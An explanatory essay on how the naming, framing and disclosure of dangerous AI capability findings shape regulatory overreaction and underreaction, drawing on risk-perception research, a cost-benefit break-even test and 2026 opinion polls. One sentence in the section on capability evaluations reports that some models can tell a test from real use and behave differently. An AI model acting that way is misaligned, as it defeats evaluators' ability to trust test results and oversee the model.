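# How the presentation of dangerous AI capabilities shapes regulatory overreaction and underreaction

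## What is being presented, and what counts as too much or too little regulation

When a company or government institute finds that an AI model can do something dangerous, someone has to decide what to call the danger, how to describe it and whom to tell. Those choices may affect how dangerous the public and policymakers think the model is, and so whether governments regulate it more or less than the danger warrants. Research on this draws on psychology, political science and the history of older technologies, because there are only a few years of AI cases to study.

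Governments have to act on thin evidence about AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Officials therefore depend heavily on other people's descriptions of what a model can do.

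### Models, tests and releases

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means able to perform a wide variety of tasks. This year's frontier model will be ordinary in a year or two, but laws need a fixed criterion. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining frontier model*, legislators have therefore defined the term by computing power, counted in arithmetic operations. The threshold is 10^25 operations in European Union law and 10^26 in California and New York, so the same model, at 5 × 10^25, is over the European threshold but under the American ones. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing its frontier AI law to affect AI governance around the world.

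Computing power is only a stand-in for dangerous capability, which is what worries people. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm if people misused the model or lost control of it, such as building software exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system) or assisting weapons work. In practice, the concern is uplift, or how much more a person can do with the model than with existing tools. A model that recites instructions anyone can find with a search engine gives almost no uplift.

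Developers and government institutes run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do under stated conditions. A tester might give the model a program with a known flaw, a set of tools and ten attempts, and count how often it breaks in. The result depends on these conditions, so a model that fails in ten attempts may succeed in a thousand, or with better tools. Some models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently, according to the safety report's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, carried by the Australian news agency AAP.

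Developers publish the results in a system card, the document that reports a model's tests, abilities and risks. These cards are hard to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* that companies often test different things, and that even when two report the same benchmark, they may have used different versions, tools or settings.

Many developers also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have committed in advance to extra safeguards. One possible safeguard is a restricted release, in which the developer gives a model only to selected users, or in stages, because of its risks. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

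None of this yields a probability of harm. An evaluation may show that a model can write a working exploit, but not how many people will try, how many will get past the safeguards, or how quickly defenders will repair the flaw. Somebody has to judge how likely a disaster is from what the model can do, and presentation can influence that step the most.

### Naming, framing and disclosure

Naming means choosing a label for a model, a danger or a level of danger. In July 2025 OpenAI launched an agent that could do research, browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, which activated the safeguards attached to that level. OpenAI could have called the level "amber" or "Level 3" and attached the same safeguards. The quoted sentence reports a decision about how to treat the product, but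 a reader who remembers only "High" may take it for a measurement.

Framing is the choice of which aspects of the same facts to stress, and in what terms. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) frames its subject in two ways on one page. The headline suggests an emergency by describing a race that humans are losing. The summary line beneath it is about the limits of today's testing systems and of how the United States governs emerging risks, which suggests a problem for engineers and administrators.

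Disclosure concerns what a developer or institute reveals about a capability, to whom, when and with what evidence. Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in widely used software. The model's developer can warn the software's maker privately and publish after the repair, publish all the details immediately, or announce the discovery without releasing any evidence. Even if the announcement were worded identically in each case, the choice would affect who could act on the discovery and who could check it.

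Real announcements combine these choices. A restricted release limits access, but it also frames the model as too dangerous for general use, regardless of the accompanying text. This makes it hard to tell from a real case which choices changed opinion.

### Overreaction and underreaction

Much of the vocabulary for "too much" and "too little" comes from Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who published on policy overreaction in 2012 and on underreaction in 2014. In his account, a government overreacts when its policy imposes costs without offsetting benefits, and underreacts when another available response would have produced a larger net benefit.

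Maor's two definitions in effect compare an overreaction with doing nothing, but an underreaction with a better policy that nobody adopted. A government can therefore do some good and still underreact, and anyone who accuses it of underreacting needs to explain what the better policy would have achieved.

Officials have to choose a response before they know its benefits, so a fair judgement of them must also consider the evidence they had at the time. *Incomplete assessments*, an article on Covid-19 policy, treats a response as proportionate if its intensity, timing and scope suit the scale of the problem, the available evidence and the wider consequences. On that basis, a regulatory overreaction is a response that imposes greater burdens than the danger could justify on the evidence then available, and a regulatory underreaction is one that is too slow or too weak for the danger, judged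 on the same evidence.

In *Disproportionate policy response*, Maor lists several ways to measure whether a policy is proportionate: asking people whether they think it is, survey experiments with invented scenarios, cost-benefit analysis, and comparison with standards drawn up by experts. The choice matters for AI warnings because if an alarming description makes people more afraid, it will probably also make a severe rule seem more proportionate to them. Their opinions then can't be used to judge whether the rule is proportionate, because the description has changed those opinions.

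Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that a disproportionate response, treated so far as a mistake, is sometimes a choice, mostly by leaders who are vulnerable to voters. They may deliberately overreact to pander to public opinion or to show how far they are willing to go, or deliberately underreact to avoid blame, which can set up a deliberate overreaction later. Maor also thinks that such policies can work. His examples include the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress set aside $700 billion for the banks within a month of Lehman Brothers' collapse and later cut the sum to $475 billion, and Mario Draghi's 2012 promise that the European Central Bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro.

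These examples don't fit his own definition well. If the rescue saved the banking system, its benefits did offset its costs, and "disproportionate" describes the size of the commitment and the dramatic language more than any imbalance between costs and benefits. The point about intention still holds, though intention is hard to prove in a given case. Maor asks for evidence that policymakers themselves saw the option as disproportionate, set their instruments to make it so, and debated the design carefully. Such evidence usually requires first-hand testimony.

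In *Rethinking disproportionate policy making by introducing proportionate politics*, Daugbjerg and McConnell object that this line of work pays too little attention to politics. Politicians perceive threats to themselves as well as to their programmes, and much of what looks disproportionate as policy can be proportionate as politics. For example, a minister who privately thinks a new model is fairly harmless may face a frightened public and an opposition demanding action. A severe rule may then be a well-judged response to the minister's political situation, even if it is a poor way to regulate the model.

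This objection seems right about why governments act as they do. It also means that a severe rule after an alarming announcement does not show that the announcement misled officials, because it may have changed voters' minds without changing the officials' own estimate of the danger. Nor does a weak rule show that officials underestimated the danger, since they can see it accurately and still be unable to move their own organisation or a powerful opponent. But the objection does not change the standard for judging whether there is too much or too little regulation, because a needless rule or a missing one harms people just as much when the decision made political sense.

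### A break-even test

Some arithmetic helps to show what a presentation would have to change in order to change a decision. Let p be the probability of the harm if nobody adopts the rule, L the loss if the harm occurs, and e the share of that loss the rule would prevent. Let C be the rule's full cost, including whatever people forgo because a useful model reaches them late or never. The rule is worth its cost when

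p × e × L > C

The left side is the loss the rule prevents on average. Dividing both sides by e × L gives the break-even probability, C / (e × L).

In an invented example, a licensing rule for frontier AI models costs $2 billion, the disaster it guards against would cost $500 billion, and the rule would prevent 40% of that loss. The rule breaks even if the probability of the disaster is 2 / (0.4 × 500), or 1%. If officials put the probability at 0.5%, the rule prevents an average loss of $1 billion, and they should reject it. If they put it at 5%, the rule prevents an average loss of $10 billion, and they should adopt it. A presentation that moves their estimate from 0.5% to 5% therefore reverses the decision, although the model hasn't changed. This is an overreaction if the evidence supported 0.5%, but it corrects an underreaction if the evidence supported 5%.

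Passing the test shows only that a rule beats doing nothing. Add a lighter rule, also invented, that costs $0.5 billion and prevents 30% of the loss:

| Probability of the disaster | Net benefit of the licensing rule | Net benefit of the lighter rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | −$1 billion | +$0.25 billion |
| 1% | $0 | +$1 billion |
| 2% | +$2 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| 3% | +$4 billion | +$4 billion |
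| 5% | +$8 billion | +$7 billion |

At 2%, the licensing rule is better than no rule, but it is still too strict because the lighter rule does better. The extra strictness is justified only above 3%.

A presentation can therefore frighten people a great deal without changing what a government ought to do. If it raises the judged probability from 5% to 20%, the licensing rule is still the better choice, whereas a rise from 2% to 4% changes which choice is better. An experiment showing that a frightening label raises concern is evidence of a change in the judged probability, or something like it. Further evidence is needed to show that the change would move the probability past the point where the better choice changes.

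Presentation can also affect the other terms. The word "catastrophic" raises the judged L, an effect psychologists study as part of dread risk. "Unstoppable" may lower the judged e, which weakens the case for regulation. At a probability of 5%, the licensing rule fails once people believe it would prevent less than 8% of the loss. Talk of uplift also affects the judged e, because a rule on one model prevents little if attackers can do the same damage without that model.

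### Why hindsight misleads

Suppose a hundred regulators each face a separate danger like the one above, with a true probability of 5%. All of them adopt the licensing rule, which cuts the chance of disaster from 5% to 3%. On average, 97 of them will see no disaster. In 95 of those cases there would have been none anyway, and in two the rule prevented it, but nobody can tell which two. So each of the 97 appears to have spent $2 billion on nothing, even though the hundred together spent $200 billion and prevented $1,000 billion of losses.

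If all hundred do nothing, ninety-five of them will look wise in hindsight. A bad rule can also look good in hindsight. At a true probability of 0.5%, the licensing rule is a waste, but the disaster still happens one time in 200 without the rule and about one time in 333 with it. When it does happen, those who demanded strict regulation seem to have been right.

A single outcome is therefore weak evidence about whether a decision was sound. A better test is whether the evidence available at the time supported the decision, but developers and officials may have had different evidence. If a developer withheld an alarming test result, officials who did little may have responded sensibly to everything they had seen. Their response was still too weak for the danger, but the fault lies in the developer's failure to disclose the result.

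### Where the test gives out

The test needs a value for p, and for a new capability there may be no record from which to calculate one. If competent people's estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, the licensing rule is not worth its cost at the low end and well worth it at the high end. The test still narrows the disagreement, because they only have to agree on whether p is above or below 1%, though sometimes they cannot agree on that either.

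Waiting for better evidence is then an option, but it has a drawback. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true probability is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%, that a year of testing would show which, and that the licensing rule costs its full $2 billion whenever it starts. Adopting the rule now has an average net benefit of $3.5 billion. Waiting avoids a rule that isn't worth its cost if the probability is 0.5%, but leaves people unprotected for a year if it is 5%. On these figures, waiting is better only if less than a tenth of the total danger falls within that year.

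The test is even harder to apply when losses are irreversible. After a $500 billion loss, the survivors can rebuild and write a better rule. If the harm might be human extinction, there is no agreed figure for L. If somebody uses an infinite one, any probability above zero justifies any cost, so every precaution passes the test, including precautions that contradict each other. Rules can also be hard to undo once companies and agencies have organised around them. When both the harm and the rule might be permanent, there is a good case for measures that a government can tighten or drop as evidence comes in, even if a stricter rule scores better on current estimates.

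## Theories of why some dangers alarm people and others do not

The break-even test treats a danger as a probability multiplied by a loss, but people seldom judge dangers that way. Car crashes kill and injure far more people than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels more dangerous. Psychologists began to measure what else goes into these judgements in the 1970s, during fierce arguments over nuclear power.

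### How people rate hazards

The best-known study is *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1978). Oregon members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) and their husbands judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Some rated the benefits and others the risks. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item five times as risky as the lowest got 50. All the participants then judged whether each item's current risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it should be.

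Finally, they rated every item on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people at risk understand it
- how well science understands it
- whether skill or care can prevent the harm
- whether the risk is new
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people dread it or can think about it calmly
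- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

These ratings overlap. For example, people usually dread a hazard that they expect to kill many at once. Factor analysis, a statistical method that combines each group of scales that rise and fall together into a single score, reduced the ratings to two dimensions. Dread risk combined catastrophe, certain death and gut-level dread. Unknown risk combined newness, delayed effects, involuntary exposure and poor understanding. The groupings vary slightly between studies, and in later work lack of control and involuntary exposure became part of dread risk.

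The participants wanted the largest reductions in the hazards they thought riskiest. The correlation was 0.66 among people who had scored risks and 0.75 among those who had scored benefits. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, reported that the higher a hazard's dread score, the more people wanted strict rules to reduce it, and that unknown risk mattered less.

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports a repeat of the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Participants ranked the 30 risks in nearly the same order as before, and the same two dimensions emerged. But the link between perceived risk and the wish to reduce it had almost disappeared, with correlations of 0.25 or less. Participants rated handguns the riskiest but on average were content to leave that risk about where it was. They also apparently wanted skiing to be twelve times safer,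 which is odd enough to make the measure suspect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who think something is very dangerous will want strict rules for it.

Slovic also argued that some accidents cause trouble out of proportion to the number of people they hurt because of their signal value, meaning what they suggest about worse events to come. A train wreck may kill many people and cause little wider disturbance, because people know roughly how trains fail. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause much more, as Three Mile Island did in 1979, because people take it as a sign that nobody fully understands or controls the system. Signal value is especially important for AI evaluations because a test result usually hurts nobody, so any alarm it causes comes from what people infer about the future.

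### Averages and individuals

Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, has criticised this research for decades. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), he mainly objects that Fischhoff and his colleagues analysed average ratings. The dimensions explain 60% or more of the variation in averages, but only about 20% in individuals' ratings.

Averaging people's ratings can make dread explain much more of the variation without making any individual's ratings easier to predict. Suppose 20% of the variation in one person's ratings comes from how dreadful the hazards are and 80% from personal quirks. If 75 people's quirks are independent, averaging their ratings leaves the 20 units of variation from dread unchanged but shrinks the 80 units from quirks to 80/75, or about one. Dread then accounts for about 20/21, or 95%, of the variation in the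 averaged ratings.

Other researchers have partly defended the model. For *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"* (1997), Marris, Langford and colleagues surveyed 131 residents of Norwich. The residents disagreed about which hazards had which traits, but most of the links between traits and perceived risk still held for individuals. In *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* (2007), Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues, working in Santiago, noticed that researchers who stopped using averages had usually changed the question too, from why some hazards frighten people more than others to why some people are more frightened than others. Each change lowered the model's fit by a similar amount. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) goes further and argues that the usual factors explain individuals better than critics had supposed.

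These replies support using the model for its original purpose, which was to predict which hazards a population will fear. It does that fairly well, but it is poor at predicting what a particular voter or minister will think. The replies do not answer Sjöberg's other objection, that people probably dread a hazard because they already consider it risky, and not the other way round. Ratings collected at one moment can't show which causes the other. Testing that requires an experiment that changes the description of a hazard but not the hazard itself.

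*Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006) concludes that novelty has little effect on how people perceive risk. This is hard to reconcile with the unknown-risk dimension, or with the expectation that people will fear AI simply because it is new.

### From an event to a public reaction

Ratings of hazards leave out how people hear about those hazards. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to account for this in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) with an idea from communications theory, in which a transmitter receives a signal, strengthens some parts, weakens others and sends it on.

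The process starts with an event, such as an accident, a leak or a report. People receive signals about it, which may contain facts, conclusions, value judgements and symbols. "The model wrote a working exploit" is a fact, "criminals could shut down hospitals" is a conclusion, and a mushroom cloud on a magazine cover is a symbol.

The signals then pass through "amplification stations": the scientists who assess the risk, the agency that manages it, journalists, campaign groups, friends and colleagues. Each picks up only some of the signals, interprets them, attaches values to them and passes on a new version. Among the influences on this process, Kasperson and colleagues single out the volume of information, open disputes about it, dramatic presentation, and words or images with strong associations. Even balanced coverage may frighten people if there is enough of it, because reassurance does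 not reliably cancel fear.

The filtering can begin with the experts. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on food and water because the public was anxious about them, although it knew that people also took in a significant amount through the air from leaded petrol. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about tainted food and water from the start, but not about the air. A government institute that tests AI models for help with weapons but not with fraud would filter the dangers of AI in much the same way.

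In the public response that follows, people rely on mental shortcuts, political groups take sides, and a place or technology may become stigmatized. Even an attempt to reassure people can have signal value. When regulators say that a pollutant poses a very low risk compared with others, people may conclude that the regulators don't care who gets hurt.

People's reactions to a danger have secondary effects, such as lost sales, higher insurance costs, new rules and distrust of institutions. Others react to those effects in turn, so the consequences spread. In the late 1980s Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated. Rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who had made it.

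### How a danger fades from view

The same process can weaken a response, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples are indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, the carcinogens that mould can leave in peanut butter. All were serious and well documented, but in 1988 the public showed relatively little interest in them.

Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, causes little public alarm. There is seldom an event to draw attention to it, because nobody falls ill on the day the gas gets in, and a case of lung cancer decades later could have had other causes. Scientists can publish an estimate of the deaths, but newspapers have no accident to photograph, nobody to blame and nothing new to report the next week. The neighbours breathe the same gas and seem fine. Because the public shows little concern, officials face little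 pressure to act, and protective work never gets done.

Personal experience can also make a danger seem smaller. Years of driving without a crash make driving feel safe, although they don't make a crash on the next journey any less likely. Some attenuation is necessary, because nobody could get through a day worrying about every hazard. It becomes a problem when it leads people to overlook a danger they could easily reduce.

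The people closest to a hazard may also play it down. Sjöberg found that experts judge most risks much as the public does, but judge the ones they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller. This is a reason to worry about developers assessing their own AI models. A developer can also make a serious result less alarming without saying anything false, by putting it deep in a long system card and describing it in technical language. And if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release may seem unremarkable.

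### Can the framework be wrong?

A framework that allows for both amplification and attenuation can explain any outcome afterwards, since its users can attribute public panic to amplification and indifference to attenuation. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* raises another old difficulty, that it is unclear whether the coverage or the risk itself is being amplified. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk for society to distort. Yet they also write about underestimation and underresponse, which only make sense if there is some standard to fall short of.

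Their defence is that they were not offering a finished theory, as they said in 1988. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes the framework as an umbrella for psychological, social and cultural theories. That seems fair, but it means the predictions have to come from those theories.

*Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, offers a better answer. It concludes that amplification did much to determine the events' social and economic effects, and that the amount of amplification was systematically related to the traits of the hazard and the event. If that is right, those traits should make it possible to forecast the reaction. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) forecasts in general terms that secondary effects are most likely after events that people dread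 or poorly understand, and that distrust of the institutions in charge adds to these effects. This forecast is an improvement because evidence could show it to be wrong, but judging how much reaction is too much still requires something like the break-even test.

### Why people repeat alarms they haven't checked

Most people who pass on a warning cannot test it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, explains why they pass it on anyway.

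One reason some dangers alarm people and others do not is that people learn from each other. Suppose everyone in a town has a private hunch about whether a waste dump is dangerous, each hunch is right 70% of the time, and people announce their views in turn. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with her own hunch. If the first two people say the dump is dangerous, a third whose hunch is that it is safe should still side with them, because two hunches outweigh one. So should everyone after her, and none of their announcements add new information.

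If the dump is harmless, the first two people will both be wrong in 9% of towns (0.3 × 0.3). Where the first two disagree, the process in effect starts again, so about 16% of towns eventually become convinced of a danger that isn't there. Pooling all the hunches in a large town would almost always give the right answer. Likewise, if the dump is dangerous, about 16% of towns will wrongly decide it is safe.

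The other reason is that people endorse the prevailing view, or keep their doubts to themselves, to avoid seeming stupid or callous. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may exaggerate her concern in case the public later decides otherwise, which misleads people who rely on her statement. Public discussion also makes the danger easier to call to mind, and people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, and Kuran and Sunstein call the self-reinforcing process an availability cascade.

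Some people try to start cascades. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs and find them in companies, governments and campaign groups, with motives that may be selfish, altruistic or both. An AI developer that publicises a dangerous capability could be one, whether it wants to warn people or to advertise.

Cascades can also lead people to overlook a danger. As one view spreads, people who disagree hear less and less support for their own, and this can happen as easily to worried people as to calm ones. A lack of news coverage has a similar effect. Deer caused 500,000 car accidents in the United States in 1996, killing 100 people, but reporters wrote far more about industrial waste.

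The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Kuran and Sunstein mostly study scares they already consider overblown, such as the one at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a buried chemical dump. They don't count failed attempts to raise alarm. They also admit that they can't say exactly why some cases depart from the pattern, and that the small chance events responsible may be impossible to identify even afterwards. Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, adds that availability accounts for only a minor part of risk perception, and that research has not clearly shown that media content influences it.

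### When the odds stop mattering

In an availability cascade, people come to think a disaster is more likely than it is. Sunstein later argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that strong emotion about an outcome leads to a different error, in which people concentrate on the outcome and pay little attention to its odds.

He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a painful electric shock, the typical participant would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%, an increase of less than half for a shock that was 99 times as likely. Sjöberg similarly finds in his surveys that once a probability is above a quite low threshold, the severity of the consequences matters more to people.

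In terms of the break-even test, someone in this state responds to the loss, L, and hardly at all to the probability, p. If a developer describes an engineered pandemic and then adds that the chance is very small, the addition will probably do little to reduce the alarm. But a legislator weighing a licensing law is in a very different position from a volunteer imagining an electric shock, because the legislator has officials to do the arithmetic and months to read it.

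### Different publics

An average can hide opposite reactions to the same danger. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1982 that people choose what to fear according to the kind of society they want to defend. Sjöberg says the data give this theory "only the most flimsy support".

Dan Kahan of Yale Law School developed a more easily tested version of the cultural theory of risk, which he calls cultural cognition. He places people on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian, and predicts that they will accept evidence of a danger more readily when doing so suits their group's values. For example, someone who dislikes interference with business will tend to doubt a danger that seems to call for such interference.

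In an experiment published in 2009, Kahan and his colleagues gave some Americans a short, balanced account of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology, which most of them knew little about, and gave others no information. Opinions divided along cultural lines only among those who read the account, with egalitarian communitarians more worried and hierarchical individualists less worried. If people react to AI in the same way, a warning could frighten some people and harden others against regulation without changing average concern, so researchers who reported only the average would miss its effect.

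### Governments that ignore a problem and then overcorrect

Public alarm affects regulation only if officials act on it. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argued in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that governments process information disproportionately. Officials can attend to only a few problems at a time, so they neglect most warnings until something forces them to address a problem, and then they overcorrect. Maor and Tosun summarise the result in *The Politics of Non-Proportionate Policy Response* as an oscillation between underreaction and overreaction.

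Much of the evidence comes from budgets. Most spending programmes change very little from year to year and a few change enormously, with fewer moderate changes than there would be if governments adjusted steadily to events. But this pattern cannot show that the large changes were too large. A government might do nothing about a danger that grows by one unit a year until protection is five units behind. If it then adds five units, it has caught up, and if it adds eight, it has overreacted by three. In both cases, the record has five quiet years followed by a jump. A sudden, sweeping AI law could be an overreaction, or it could be the regulation that should have arrived gradually over the previous five years.

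### Predictions about AI announcements

These theories are specific enough to be wrong about how people will respond when a developer or institute announces a dangerous capability.

1. If two announcements report the same test result, the one that stresses catastrophe, loss of control and harm to people who never chose the risk will cause more concern and more support for strict regulation. Stressing that the capability is new will do much less, if Sjöberg is right. If concern rises but support for regulation doesn't, the 2013 replication will look like a better guide than the 1978 study.

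2. A harmless test result that suggests a developer does not understand or control its own model will get more coverage and political attention than a familiar harm such as fraud, even when the fraud is costing people more. This follows from signal value, and from the way familiar harms fade.

3. Adding a low probability to a vivid description of a disaster will hardly reduce support for strict rules. The same figure will make more difference when the description is dry. If people respond to the odds equally in both cases, probability neglect is a poor explanation of how they react to AI.

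4. When experts publicly dispute a warning, the theories disagree about what will happen. Kasperson and colleagues expect more concern about a danger people already fear, because the dispute suggests that nobody understands it. Kuran and Sunstein's account implies less, because one open dissenter makes it easier for other doubters to speak and so weakens the cascade. Kahan's work implies that the public will split, with people believing the experts who seem to share their values.

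5. Governments will do little about most warnings and then a great deal about one. The size of the response will depend more on how long they have neglected the problem than on how dangerous the latest model is. A steady run of small measures, each suited to a new finding, would count against Jones and Baumgartner.

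## Surveys and media studies of AI risk

Opinion polls can't test most of those predictions, because pollsters rarely describe the same danger in two ways and compare the answers. Polls show what people think before a developer or institute announces anything. Most Americans are worried about AI and want more regulation of it, but in mid-2026 very few ranked it among the most important political issues.

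### Dread, control and familiarity

Some poll questions about AI touch on the traits rated in the 1978 hazard study, though pollsters don't usually use its nine scales. The question closest to dread is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

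People also worry about control. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on a survey of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties. But when the Quinnipiac University Poll made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. This is consistent with the idea that people dread hazards they can't control, because the people at risk can't control a terrorist with an AI model either.

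Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) studied familiarity with AI risks in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* by giving 960 Americans scenarios about an invented chatbot. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of failures that began with a developer's choices about data or release. Dangerous capabilities are probably even harder to notice, since few people ask a chatbot for a working exploit. Most people know of them only from developers, officials and journalists.

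### Why polls on extinction give such different figures

The share of Americans who seem to fear extinction depends heavily on the question asked. In the Quinnipiac survey, 73% were concerned about human survival. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Only 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct when the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

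The samples and dates differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the wording. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can be very concerned about it without thinking it likely. A politician could accurately quote 73% to show that the public is frightened, or 27% to show that most people don't expect a disaster. Neither figure can be used as the probability in the break-even test.

Questions about AI in general have the same problem. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples. In June, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer that Pew offered. In March, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more harm or more good in their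 daily lives, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. Negative answers were about as common in both surveys, but positive answers were almost four times as common in Quinnipiac's.

All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, so the wording affects the size of the majority more than its direction. But Americans are not typical, since Gallup found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it polled (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

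### Worried, but about other things first

Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. Another 25% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't name it as a top issue.

Among the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely, about 7% ranked AI as a top issue (roughly 2% of all voters), compared with about 5% of the other 73% (roughly 4% of all voters). Rounding makes both figures uncertain, but expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to have made little difference to whether a voter treated it as a priority.

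Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Another possibility is that some respondents agree with an alarming statement without firmly believing it. If so, the 27% overstates fear of extinction, and the gap between concern and salience is smaller than it looks.

Attitudes to AI worsened during 2026, though it is unclear by how much. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become less favourable after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) described a faster change. But in the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September, although Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in between and warnings about rogue AI agents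 had been in the news.

This evidence doesn't establish whether AI also moved up voters' lists of priorities. The 6% figure is from early June, and the autumn figures measure concern. A voter can be more worried about AI in September than in March and still care most about the cost of living.

If salience does rise, it may rise suddenly. Jain draws a parallel with abortion, where polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 once the Supreme Court had done it. A similar jump after an AI disaster would fit Jones and Baumgartner's pattern of neglect followed by overcorrection.

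### What kinds of regulation people want

Many Americans wanted more regulation even before the Mythos announcement. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted between 17 February and 20 March. In it, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much. Pessimists about AI were more likely to say "too little", but many optimists said so too. The figure was 83% among people who expected AI's effects to be very negative and 43% among those who expected them to be very positive.

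The Annenberg figures are compatible with the 2013 hazard study, in which perceived risk was only weakly related to the wish for more safety. That study compared hazards with each other, while the Annenberg figures compare people's views of a single technology.

In July 2026, researchers reported a conjoint experiment on AI policy preferences in seven countries with different political and economic systems. Participants judged policy packages whose features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature raised or lowered support. Participants strongly favoured regulating AI. They generally preferred safety to innovation, public oversight to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones. The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally.

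That last result resembles Slovic's finding about dread, but it is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment because the researchers could randomize the policies but not people's existing beliefs about how unpredictable AI is.

Large majorities support some specific safety rules. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults on 18–19 June, 89% wanted companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems. The same share wanted independent review before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block the release of a risky system.

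People can agree with such proposals in a survey without giving anything up. The Quinnipiac University Poll mentioned a drawback, and 86% still supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But people who want AI to slow down would hardly see that as a drawback, and 64% of adults in the AP-NORC survey thought it was developing too fast. Asking whether people would accept a delay to a new cancer drug would be a harder test of their support, since 57% in the Annenberg survey expected AI to help medical research.

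In the Verasight survey, 43% thought the AI industry's proposals for regulating itself were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. A developer that warns about its own model and then recommends a rule may face the same suspicion about its motives.

### How the alternative changes the answer

The clearest evidence on wording comes from the AI Policy Institute, which has a stake in the result because it campaigns for AI regulation, although it describes its research as independent. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June and asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%.

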